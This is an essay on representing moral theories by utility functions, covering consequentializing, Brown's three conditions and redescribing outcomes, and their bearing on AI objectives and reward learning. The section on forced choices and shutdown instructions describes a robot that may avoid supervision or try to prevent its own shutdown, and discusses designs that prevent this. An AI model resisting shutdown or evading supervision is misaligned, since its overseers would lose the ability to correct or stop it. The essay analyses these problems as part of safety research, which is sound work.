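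Without independence, the ranking need not be additive. Suppose we evaluate each person's prospects by giving the worse half of the possibilities twice the weight of the better half. An even chance of 4 or 15 is then worth (2 × 4 + 15)/3, or about 7.7, which is less than a certainty of 8. So two people at 8 each are better than one at 4 and one at 15, despite having less total welfare. This is rank-weighted equality for two people. McCarthy and colleagues prove that, for a fixed population, their conditions are compatible with any ranking of risk-free distributions that is impartial between people. The conditions still imply that Diamond's coin toss is no better than giving the kidney to Ann, because swapping Ann and Bob in one of the two equally likely outcomes makes no difference.

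## If almost any ranking has a utility function, does having one mean anything?

Knowing that a moral view has a utility function may seem uninformative, because so many views have one. A commenter on lukeprog's LessWrong post *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function* argues that every agent trivially has one, since we can assign 1 to whatever the agent wants to do and 0 to everything else.

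The complaint is most serious for theories about what people ought to do. Most of the utility functions so far have represented a ranking of outcomes that the moral view supplies. But we can instead start from a theory's verdicts about acts and work backwards to a ranking of outcomes that would produce them. Philosophers call this consequentializing, because it turns the theory into a form of consequentialism, on which an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome.

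*Act and value* (Oddie and Milne, 1991) examined whether expected value can represent moral theories. In 1993, James Dreier gave a general method, which is to include in an act's consequences whatever features of the act are relevant under the theory. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence.

Douglas Portmore uses the method to combine the consequentialist idea that it is always permissible to bring about the best outcome with the verdicts of common-sense morality, both of which he finds attractive. Unlike utilitarianism, common-sense morality does not let us kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure.

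### A ban on lying

Peterson (2008) applies the recipe to Kant's claim that lying is always wrong, by assigning a high utility to telling the truth and a low one to lying. This is enough if the only choice is between a lie and the truth, but representing Kant's claim gets harder when one lie would prevent others.

Suppose Ann could tell a lie on Monday. In one case, her lie would stop Bert from telling two lies later in the week. In another, it would stop her from telling two lies herself, one on Tuesday and one on Wednesday. The ban forbids her to lie in either case. The table compares three utility functions, with the option each one favours in bold:

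| What the function counts | Bert's lies: Ann lies | Bert's lies: she doesn't | Her own later lies: Ann lies | Her own later lies: she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lies | **−1** | −2 | **−1** | −2 |
| Ann's lies | −1 | **0** | **−1** | −2 |
| Ann's lies on Monday | −1 | **0** | −1 | **0** |

The first function is highest when the total number of lies is lowest, so maximizing it requires Ann to lie in both cases. A heavier penalty for lying would not change this, because it would multiply both totals by the same number.

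A utility function that counts only Ann's lies works when Ann is choosing, but Bert needs a different one. If the choice is between a world where Ann lies once and a world where Bert lies twice, the ban on lying requires Bert to choose the first and Ann to choose the second. No single ranking can put each world above the other, so the ranking has to be relative to the agent.

Under the second function, Ann should still lie on Monday to prevent her own later lies. The third avoids this, but on Tuesday she needs a different function, one that counts Tuesday's lies. The ranking therefore seems to be relative to time as well. One LessWrong commenter concludes that there is no stable "Kantian utility function" over whole histories of the world. Another replies that Tuesday's function can keep an infinite penalty for lying on Monday, since by then nobody can change what happened.

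We could extend this reply by giving each day's lies priority over all later ones. If Ann tells at most one lie a day, the penalties could be 1/3 for Monday, 1/9 for Tuesday, 1/27 for Wednesday, and so on, like the values for an endless list of yes-or-no tests. By Tuesday, nothing she does can change Monday's penalty, so the same function forbids her to lie on any day. But if happiness only breaks ties, this function also requires her to give up any amount of happiness on Monday to avoid a lie next year, which a ban on lying does not require.

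The relative rankings also imply strange things about value. S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that an absolute ban on lying requires Ann to treat her lie now as infinitely worse than the same lie told by someone else, or by herself next week.

### Brown's three conditions

Some philosophers have claimed that every moral theory can take a consequentialist form. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that this is false once we define consequentialism precisely. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice between finitely many worlds, the right options are the highest-ranked ones. The definition concerns only which acts are right, not why they are right. Brown proves that a theory meets it exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

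- **Agent neutrality:** which worlds it is right to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** in every choice, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice where x is available.

In this ranking, x is at least as good as y if x is right when x and y are the only options. The ranking is complete because there are no dilemmas. To see that it is transitive, suppose x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, but x is not at least as good as z.

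1. In a choice between x and z, only z is right. By dominance, x is wrong whenever z is available, so x is wrong in a choice between all three.
2. If y were right in that three-way choice, then by dominance x would be wrong in a choice between x and y. But x is right there, so y is wrong in the three-way choice.
3. If z were right in the three-way choice, then y would be wrong in a choice between y and z. But y is right there, so z is wrong in the three-way choice too.
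4. Nothing is then right in the three-way choice, which would be a dilemma.

Some theories have no such single ranking. They include theories that forbid each person to violate rights even to prevent more violations by others, absolutist theories whose prohibitions can conflict, and "satisficing" theories, which ask only for a good enough outcome.

The satisficing case shows how dominance fails. Suppose an option is right if its total wellbeing is at least 80% of the highest available. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the minimum is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. If we replace the 120 with 60, the minimum falls to 80, and both 80 and 100 are right. So 80 can be right even though 100 is available.

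But the satisficer still has a utility function for outcomes, namely total wellbeing, even though there is no function that the satisficer says we must always maximize. Brown's result therefore limits consequentializing, but it doesn't show that no utility function can represent these theories' betterness orderings.

Consequentializers can respond by using several rankings. For example, we could give Ann and Bert a utility function each. Brown objects that if we combined these into one ranking of world-and-person pairs, the combined ranking would have to compare Ann's position in one world with Bert's in another. No verdict depends on those comparisons, so many different rankings would fit the verdicts equally well. This is a good reason to deny that everyone is maximizing a single thing called "the good", but it doesn't prevent each person from having a utility function.

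A theory can also use two rankings for the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a case where you can take two painkillers to end your own moderate pain or give one each to two strangers to end theirs. Suppose each person's relief is worth 1. If one ranking counts only other people's wellbeing, taking the pills scores 0 and giving them away scores 2. If the other ranking gives your own wellbeing ten times its usual weight, the scores are 10 and 2. Neither option wins in both rankings, so a theory that forbids an act only if some alternative beats it in both lets you do either.

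Peterson has proposed handling moral dilemmas by ranking the options in a circle. Each option then ranks below some other, which reproduces the verdict that every option is wrong, but no utility function can represent such a ranking. Dreier instead dismisses theories with such dilemmas as implausible.

Brown thinks these limits are good news for consequentialism because they show that it has some content. He uses "the good" to mean whatever we ought to maximize, just as "phlogiston" meant whatever burning objects release. Nothing fitted that description, and opponents of consequentialism can say that nothing fits the description of the good either.

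### Verdicts, explanations and calculations

A function that reproduces all of a theory's verdicts might also explain them or give us a practical way to work them out, but it doesn't have to.

The encyclopedia illustrates the difference with a theory that acts are right because they accord with God's will, and that God wills us to keep the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes where the agent keeps the commandments above those where the agent breaks one. The two theories agree about every act. But if a believer became convinced that God wills us to torture children, the first theory would imply that torture is right, while the second would not change.

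The translation also works in reverse. We can turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by adding that an act respects humanity exactly when it maximizes pleasure. This makes it hard to accept Peterson's claim that consequentializing reveals an important asymmetry in consequentialism's favour. A LessWrong commenter similarly observes that someone who maximizes utility is following a rule without exceptions, "always choose the act that maximizes utility".

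Dreier accepts that the translation goes both ways and concludes that the distinction is unimportant. He thinks only a theory's verdicts matter, so a theory and its consequentialist counterpart differ no more than the same temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. He doubts that we have any idea of a good outcome that is independent of what we ought to choose. Dreier sees no real disagreement between someone who says equality makes outcomes better and someone who says only that it helps make acts right, if equality plays the same role in both their theories.

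Schroeder replies that many theories treat goodness as only one of the things that determine what we should choose. Robert Nozick described a theory that maximizes the happiness of all living beings but forbids sacrificing any human for others. Happiness comes in degrees and allows trade-offs, while the prohibition divides acts into permitted and forbidden. It is therefore reasonable to call happiness "goodness" and the prohibition something else.

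Merging goodness and violations into one ranking can hide the difference between wrong acts that do more good than the permissible alternatives and wrong acts that do less. Suppose a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes, and this is wrong even though it has a better outcome than any permissible alternative. A ranking based on verdicts must put the vaccination below every permissible option. The vaccination may then rank next to giving slightly too little to charity, which is also wrong but does less good than the permissible alternatives. Separate numbers for goodness and for violations would distinguish these cases.

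Nozick and others have also called consequentialized theories gimmicky. Someone who adopts an infinite penalty for Ann's lies only because it gives the right verdict has not explained why she shouldn't lie. This is a problem for Portmore, who wants the ranking to explain the verdicts, but not for Dreier, who thinks a theory and its consequentialized version say the same thing, or for people who use the utility function only as a tool.

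Portmore answers that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, so Ann has an independent reason to prefer a world where Bert lies twice to one where she lies once. He also adjusts judgments about preferences and judgments about right acts in light of each other, instead of deriving the ranking from the verdicts, so the result may differ from the original theory. For example, if that theory says you ought to report your daughter to the police, but you think you ought to prefer a world where you don't, you have to give up at least one of these judgments. A ranking constrained by independent judgments can explain something, but it is no longer guaranteed to match every verdict.

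Mark Schroeder argues that "best relative to Ann" is a technical notion with no clear connection to ordinary goodness, so a theory that uses it loses the original appeal of bringing about the best outcome. Portmore replies that the appeal comes from doing what produces the outcome you have most reason to prefer, and it seems fitting for parents to prefer their own child's safety to another child's.

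Christopher Howard objects that the explanation gives the wrong reason. If the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth, the reason not to kill seems to be your victim's value, not a self-indulgent preference for not being a killer yourself. The encyclopedia answers that the victim's value could explain why you ought to prefer not to kill, and this preference could then explain why killing is wrong. That is consistent, but someone who already thinks the victim's value makes the killing wrong may see no need to bring in the preference.

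The general recipe does not help us work out what to do. It ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of impermissible ones, so we have to know which acts are permissible before we can assign the utilities.

Seth Lazar consequentializes to extend a deontological theory from cases where we know all the relevant facts to cases where we don't. But the theory's verdicts when we know the facts may not determine what it should recommend when we don't. Suppose a theory bans lying, and no lie could ever bring Ann a benefit of more than 5. A penalty of either 10 or 1,000 for lying would then rule out every lie when she knows whether she is lying. But suppose an act has a benefit of 1 and a 1% chance of involving a lie. With the smaller penalty, its expected value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so she should do it. With the larger, it is 1 − 10 = −9, so she shouldn't. The ban doesn't determine which penalty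 is right, so someone has to choose.

Some Kantians would reject the question. Schroeder argues that if duty concerns the principle a person acts on, an act either fulfils the duty or does not, and there is no probability of fulfilment to calculate.

A convenient form can also influence what people value. Economists often use disability-adjusted life years, a summary measure of population health, to compare the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. Schroeder reports that in 1996 Christopher Murray cited much evidence that people care how health is distributed, but left distribution out of the measure because the evidence conflicted and the reasons for including it were contentious. A utility function can easily include distribution, but the simplest version, which omits it, became the default.

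### When every difference makes a new outcome

Consequentializing builds features of acts into outcomes. If we can build in anything we like, even a circular ranking gets a utility function. Take the circle of three pains, in which the agony is better than the strong pain, the strong pain is better than the mild pain, and the mild pain is better than the agony. Suppose we count a pain as a different outcome depending on what the alternative was:

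| Choice | Utility 1 | Utility 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Agony or strong pain | Agony instead of strong pain | Strong pain instead of agony |
| Strong or mild pain | Strong pain instead of mild | Mild pain instead of strong |
| Mild pain or agony | Mild pain instead of agony | Agony instead of mild pain |

There are now six outcomes, and each occurs in only one choice. The circle has disappeared, although nobody has changed their mind about which pain to choose. The same redescription works for any pattern of choices between pairs, so transitivity no longer rules out any pattern. The psychologist Amos Tversky warned that without limits on redescription, decision theory "becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

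Yet some redescriptions are reasonable. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss an example of Amartya Sen's. Someone takes the middle slice of cake when there are three sizes, but the smallest when only the smallest and middle slices are on offer, because it is polite not to take the largest slice available. These choices seem inconsistent if only the size of the slice counts as the outcome. They are consistent if taking the largest slice available is a different outcome from taking the same slice when a larger one is there. The reply to Diamond's coin toss, which counts the fairness of the toss as part of the outcome, is also a redescription.

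Broome proposes a limit. We should distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example, which Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, analyses in detail, is about Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If that is a good reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home, he can rank his options without a circle:

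1. Home, when the alternative is Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, when the alternative is mountaineering

If it isn't a good reason, the first and last options are the same outcome and his preferences are circular. Broome also considers letting Maurice treat them as different outcomes but requiring him to be indifferent between them. The result is the same, because he cannot be indifferent between the top and bottom of this list while ranking the options in between.

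Broome's proposal makes transitivity informative again, but only by relying on judgments about which preferences are rational. He argues that followers of Hume who think reason requires only consistency cannot criticize any pattern of choices, however circular, unless they accept such judgments.

Dreier suggests asking instead what the person cares about. If Maurice never thought about cowardice, an excuse someone else invents for him does not make his preferences consistent. To find out whether he cares about cowardice, we could ask whether he prefers staying at home, with Rome as the alternative, to mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because the first option requires the alternative to be Rome, not mountaineering.

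Mamou objects that this question can miss the person's real reason. Mauricette has the same circular preferences as Maurice, but only because she gets homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home. Her reason seems as good as his, yet it distinguishes two ways of visiting Rome, not two ways of staying at home. Asking about every possible distinction would solve this but require her to make a great many impossible comparisons.

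Baccelli and Mongin prefer Dreier's approach to Broome's, but think that neither goes far enough. Even a reasonable redescription often saves a consistency condition only by making it no longer apply to the case. They want redescriptions to be part of a developed theory, such as one that first removes the options a social norm forbids and then requires consistent choices from the rest. In the cake example, even this theory's consistency condition holds only because it doesn't apply, since politeness forbids the middle slice when there are two. Schwarz would keep the rule of maximizing expected utility and give it substance by constraining the utility function.

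Applied to moral views, Broome's test gives different results for the pains and the lies. A year of agony feels the same whether the alternative was a strong pain or a mild one. Unless there is some other reason to prefer one case to the other, they count as the same outcome, and the circular ranking has no utility function. But many people think Ann has a reason to care whether a lie is hers or Bert's, so a function that distinguishes the two lies relies on a difference that her moral view already treats as important.

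## What does the difference mean for the objectives given to AI systems?

Several AI researchers have argued that no utility function can capture human values, or that designers should not give one to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions. These arguments rely on moral conditions that conflict, on options that nobody can rank, or on absolute priorities. They depend little on organic unities or other failures of addition. But such failures do cause problems for some common training methods, which add up scores for single steps or decisions.

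### Conditions that no ranking can meet

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against utility functions for systems such as autonomous weapons and software that allocates doctors' time. He starts from impossibility theorems about populations. One of them, due to Arrhenius, combines four conditions that each seem hard to reject. Four populations show how they conflict:

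| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at a welfare of 100 |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 101 and a huge number at 1 |
| B | As many people as in A+, all at 3 |
| C | As many people as in A+, all at 4 |

1. A+ is at least as good as A, because it makes the original people better off and adds only lives worth living.
2. B is at least as good as A+ if the added group is large enough, because B is equal and almost everyone in it is better off.
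3. C is better than B, because everyone is better off.
4. A is at least as good as C, if A is a population so good that no number of lives with very low welfare could be better.

These judgments form a circle, so every complete and transitive ranking must reject at least one of them. Total utilitarianism rejects the fourth judgment and has a utility function. The theorem therefore limits which rankings are available but does not describe a ranking that lacks a utility function. Learning values from people's choices does not avoid the problem, as Eckersley notes, because a complete and transitive learned ranking must also reject at least one of the judgments.

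Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build an AI system that rejects one condition while people disagree about which to reject. One of his alternatives is to leave some outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two steps in the circle must then be undecided, because transitivity would settle the last step if all the others held. The system also needs a policy for undecided cases, such as asking a person.

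His other alternative is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Each ranking is inconsistent with at least one of the four steps, so the steps' probabilities of being rejected add up to at least 1, and at least one step's probability is 25% or more. In a circle of n steps, at least one step's probability is 1/n or more. This proposal is compatible with utility functions, since each ranking can have its own.

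### Values with no common measure

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. These options may differ so much that neither is better and they are not equally good. If so, the person's ranking is incomplete, and a utility function can only approximate it.

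*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. This conclusion needs a further premise. A view that gives liberty absolute priority over equality does not measure them on a common scale, but it can still rank every outcome, and a utility function can represent that ranking if liberty comes in only a few levels.

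The missing premise, which Wang (2025) identifies in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, is that we cannot rank some of the options themselves. Wang supports it with the small-improvement argument, but exempts pure utilitarianism and John Rawls's strictly ordered principles of justice because they supposedly leave no hard choices. Philosophers who think hard choices only reflect our ignorance would reject the premise.

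If we grant it, no single utility function can represent the ranking, but a set of them can. Wang proposes building an AI agent from several reward models that weigh its objectives slightly differently, and treating one option as better only if all the models agree. Suppose the agent is choosing a holiday and uses two models:

| Option | Value for money | Architecture | Total with weights of 0.45 and 0.55 | Total with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 |
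|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 4 | 8 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Lisbon | 8 | 4 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 8.2 | 4 | 5.89 | 6.31 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper | 10 | 4 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

The models rank Lisbon and Barcelona in different orders, and a slight price cut does not change this, so the agent can recognize the choice as hard. After a large price cut, both models rank Lisbon higher. Pareto optimization, another common method, eliminates an option only if some alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. It would leave the choice undecided even after the large price cut. Wang points out that it would also fail to rank preventing the Holocaust above having a piece of cake.

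Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone the problem, because the system must eventually act, and then it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time. But choosing arbitrarily between unranked options does not imply that one is better. The arbitrary choices just have to be consistent. If the system picks at random each time, it might exchange the slightly cheaper Lisbon trip for Barcelona, then Barcelona for the original Lisbon trip, and end up paying more for the same holiday. It can avoid this by always using the same column of the table, which is a one-way representation of the ranking.

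Spizzirri also argues that any fixed specification of values will fit poorly with the world that advanced AI creates. This objection applies to a fixed set of functions or list of principles as much as to a single utility function.

### Forced choices and shutdown instructions

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that safe AI systems need both incomplete preferences and absolute priorities. It models a robot that learns what a person wants from the person's choices and can act or let the person decide. If the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does better by avoiding supervision. If the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain what the person wants, the robot does better by deciding alone.

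Someone who cannot rank two options may seem to be making errors when they choose between them. Suppose option x scores 10 and 2 on two values, and option y scores 4 and 7. A person forced to choose repeatedly may weigh the values slightly differently each time. Option x has the higher weighted total whenever the first value gets more than 5/11 of the weight. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the person chooses x about 82% of the time. A robot that assumes there is always a best option will treat the inconsistency as error.

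Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to report that options are incomparable. Their argument is a good reason to collect better data, but it does not show that a robot must allow for incomplete preferences to be safe. In their own model, a robot that is uncertain what a person wants may still defer to them even when they seem to make errors.

One argument for absolute priorities concerns a robot that should shut down when told to and otherwise keep working. Whether shutting down is better depends on whether the robot was told to, just as the value of happiness depends on character in the Kantian ordering. If the training data leave out the instruction, the robot learns a fixed preference for or against shutting down, and may try to cause or prevent its own shutdown. A utility function can avoid this by including a bonus for doing as instructed.

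The bonus for obeying the instruction has to outweigh anything the robot could gain by disobeying. If each task is worth at most 10, a bonus of more than 30 is enough for three tasks, but no fixed bonus is enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would make all obedient acts equally good, so it fails for the same reason as infinite values for superior goods. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give obeying the instruction lexical priority over the tasks.

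They need this only because they let the value of the tasks grow without limit. The formula for rights violations and welfare would also work here. If T is the total value of the tasks, which is never negative, an outcome can be worth T/(1 + T), plus 1 if the robot obeys. Like any such formula, it would still allow some small risks of disobedience.

Strict rules can also block ordinary actions. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving to fetch coffee, because any drive could kill someone. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem.

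### Rewards added up step by step

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward for each step usually depends only on the system's current state and the action it takes. The value of a course of action is the sum of these rewards, often with less weight on later ones. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected total of some reward.

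Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no reward function of the usual kind. Their simplest example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose its state is its position and it may start on any square. To make "always go left" and "always go up" both best from every square, the rewards must make both moves equally good on every square. But then a robot that alternates between left and up earns just as much reward.

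In another example, the system has to choose each of two actions in exactly one of two states. This has the same structure as the bomb with two switches, so any sum of rewards that makes the two acceptable patterns best makes the other two equally good. Suppose instead that the only unacceptable pattern is choosing the second action in both states. Rewards of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second then give the three acceptable patterns totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0, so the acceptable patterns all rank higher but are not equally good.

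Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in small simulated environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward function. They give an efficient method for finding a reward function for a given task and environment, or showing that none exists.

### When adding history helps

The grid robot's task has a reward function if its state includes its last move. We can then give it a reward of 1 for every move that repeats the one before.

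Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show how far this method extends. They consider rankings of gambles over histories, where a history lists everything the system observes and does. If such a ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, it has an expected-utility form with some utility function u. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far:

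reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

When we add up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one. A sum of rewards can therefore represent any interaction between steps, as long as each reward can depend on everything that came before.

For rewards that depend only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition. It implies that for every step t and any two continuations A and B,

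u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. An earlier step can thus shrink or cancel the difference between two continuations, like an attenuator or a disabler, but it cannot reverse it.

Promises violate the fifth condition. If you promise to visit your mother on Saturday, it is better to go on Saturday, and if you promise to visit on Sunday, it is better to go on Sunday. Under the condition, the first judgment implies that Saturday is better without any promise, while the second implies that Sunday is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give promises as an example of what such rewards cannot easily express. The remedy is to include the promise in what the system observes, for example as a calendar entry, so that visiting on Saturday after promising Saturday is a different step from visiting on Saturday after promising Sunday.

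Letting rewards depend on history doesn't always help. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the task requires a particular action in a state that the system never reaches if it acts correctly everywhere else. A system that would choose wrongly there has the same history as one that would choose correctly, so no reward based on history can distinguish them. A designer who cares what a system would have done in other circumstances faces this problem.

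Recording history also doesn't help if the ranking of gambles violates one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Recording how a patient was chosen can deal with the coin toss for a kidney, but if the ranking of the histories themselves is incomplete or circular, no sum of rewards can represent it.

A system can't practically learn about every possible history one by one. With 10 possible steps at each moment, there are 10²⁰ histories of 20 steps. Often the system needs to remember only a short summary of the history. For example, to share goods so that the person with the fewest has as many as possible, it needs to remember only how many each person has received. If the first good goes to Ann, the smaller of Ann's and Bob's totals stays at 0. Giving Bob the second good raises the smaller total to 1 and earns a reward of 1, while giving it to Ann earns no reward.

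### Learning values one case at a time

Designers also rely on sums when they learn values from people's choices. They might describe two patients who need the same kidney, ask who should get it, repeat this for many cases, and look for scores that fit the answers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) investigates what this method misses.

In Flanigan and Si's model, a decision rule specifies what to do in every possible case. A person has several priorities, such as saving the most people, protecting family members or sharing benefits equally. Each priority is a complete and transitive ranking of whole rules. With finitely many rules, each priority has a utility function, and the model adds these functions together, weighting each by the priority's importance to the person. The total is a sum over priorities, but it may not be a sum over cases.

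Suppose there are two goods to give out, and a rule decides whether each goes to Ann or Bob. The person answering the questions is related to Ann, and gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family a weight of 0.1:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets both | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ann gets the first, Bob the second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Bob gets the first, Ann the second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
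| Bob gets both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now we ask the person who should get the first good. Equality favours Ann by 1 if Bob will get the second good, and favours Bob by 1 if Ann will get it, but the question does not mention the second good. If the person averages over the two possibilities, equality has no effect on the answer. Family favours Ann either way. The same happens when we ask about the second good, so the answers look like those of someone who cares only about family. A learner that scores each decision separately will recommend giving Ann both goods, which is worth 0.1 to the person, compared with 0.95 for sharing.

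More questions of this kind would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that if a priority cancels out in this way for every question, it could have any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 without changing the pattern of answers. Changing the weight would only make the answers look more or less noisy. This holds even if the learner knows that the person may care about equality, because the list of possible effects, here +1 and −1, is the same whether we ask how much better Ann is than Bob or how much better Bob is than Ann. Any way of combining the effects that ignores their order therefore gives both recipients equal support.

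The proof depends on that assumption about how people answer. Someone who pictures the current distribution of goods, instead of weighing all possibilities equally, might favour whoever has received less so far. Their concern for equality would then affect the data, although a learner could wrongly model it as favouritism.

In less symmetrical cases, a priority does affect the answers but can mislead the learner. Suppose someone cares only about proportionality and thinks Ann should get 60% of the goods and Bob 40%. If we penalize each division of two goods by the squared difference from each target, giving both to Ann scores −0.32, giving them one each scores −0.02, and giving both to Bob scores −0.72. Giving either good to Ann rather than Bob therefore raises the score by 0.70 if the other good goes to Bob and lowers it by 0.30 if the other goes to Ann. Averaged over these two cases, giving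 her the good scores 0.20 higher, so the learner gives her both, although the person would much rather they got one each.

Flanigan and Si show that the priority of equal treatment, which holds that a rule should give the same decision in cases that differ only in something like race or sex, can also cancel out completely. Some other priorities produce answers that no set of scores for single decisions can fit, so answers that look inconsistent may come from a consistent view about the whole rule.

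Standard models of choice assume that no priority depends on other cases. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, turns differences in score into probabilities of choosing each option. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people for their priorities directly and using them to interpret their answers. When a priority cancels out completely, designers also need to ask different questions. In the example, asking whether Ann should get both goods or each person should get one would immediately reveal the concern for equality.

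### Letting people report indecision

People may also find a question hard because their priorities conflict. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews in which people compared patients for a kidney transplant. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, in 18 of them.

The model keeps the evidence for the two options separate. If a person's priorities support one option with a strength of 0.50 and the other with 0.45, the person is in conflict, as they might be when choosing between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers. If the strengths are 0.02 and 0.01, the person is indifferent. A model that kept only the difference between the two strengths would treat both cases as near ties.

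Flanigan and Si simulated people who choose between candidates described by five features and who give each feature a hidden weight. They first tested what happens if undecided people have to answer anyway, and the learner does not know how they decide:

| How undecided people answer | Average loss from the learned rule | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority that favours an option | 1.1% | 17% |
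| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is a fraction of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices. The learned rules did well on typical cases but could do very badly on unusual ones.

Next, the simulated people could report that they were undecided. With moderate levels of indecision, the learner's estimates of the weights were close to the truth after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, the total error was 0.014, on a scale where the maximum is 2. The error was 0.16 for a learner that received only forced choices, even though those choices followed exactly the model it assumed, and 0.34 for one that discarded every undecided answer. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the two sides are nearly balanced or that neither matters much. The results were almost the same whether or not people distinguished conflict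 from indifference.

The results might be worse with real people, who could claim to be undecided to avoid the effort of choosing. The benefit may also be smaller with random questions, since the learner in these simulations picked the most informative questions it could. All the simulated priorities were separable across cases, so the simulations do not show that reports of indecision would reveal a concern for equality that cancels out of every answer.
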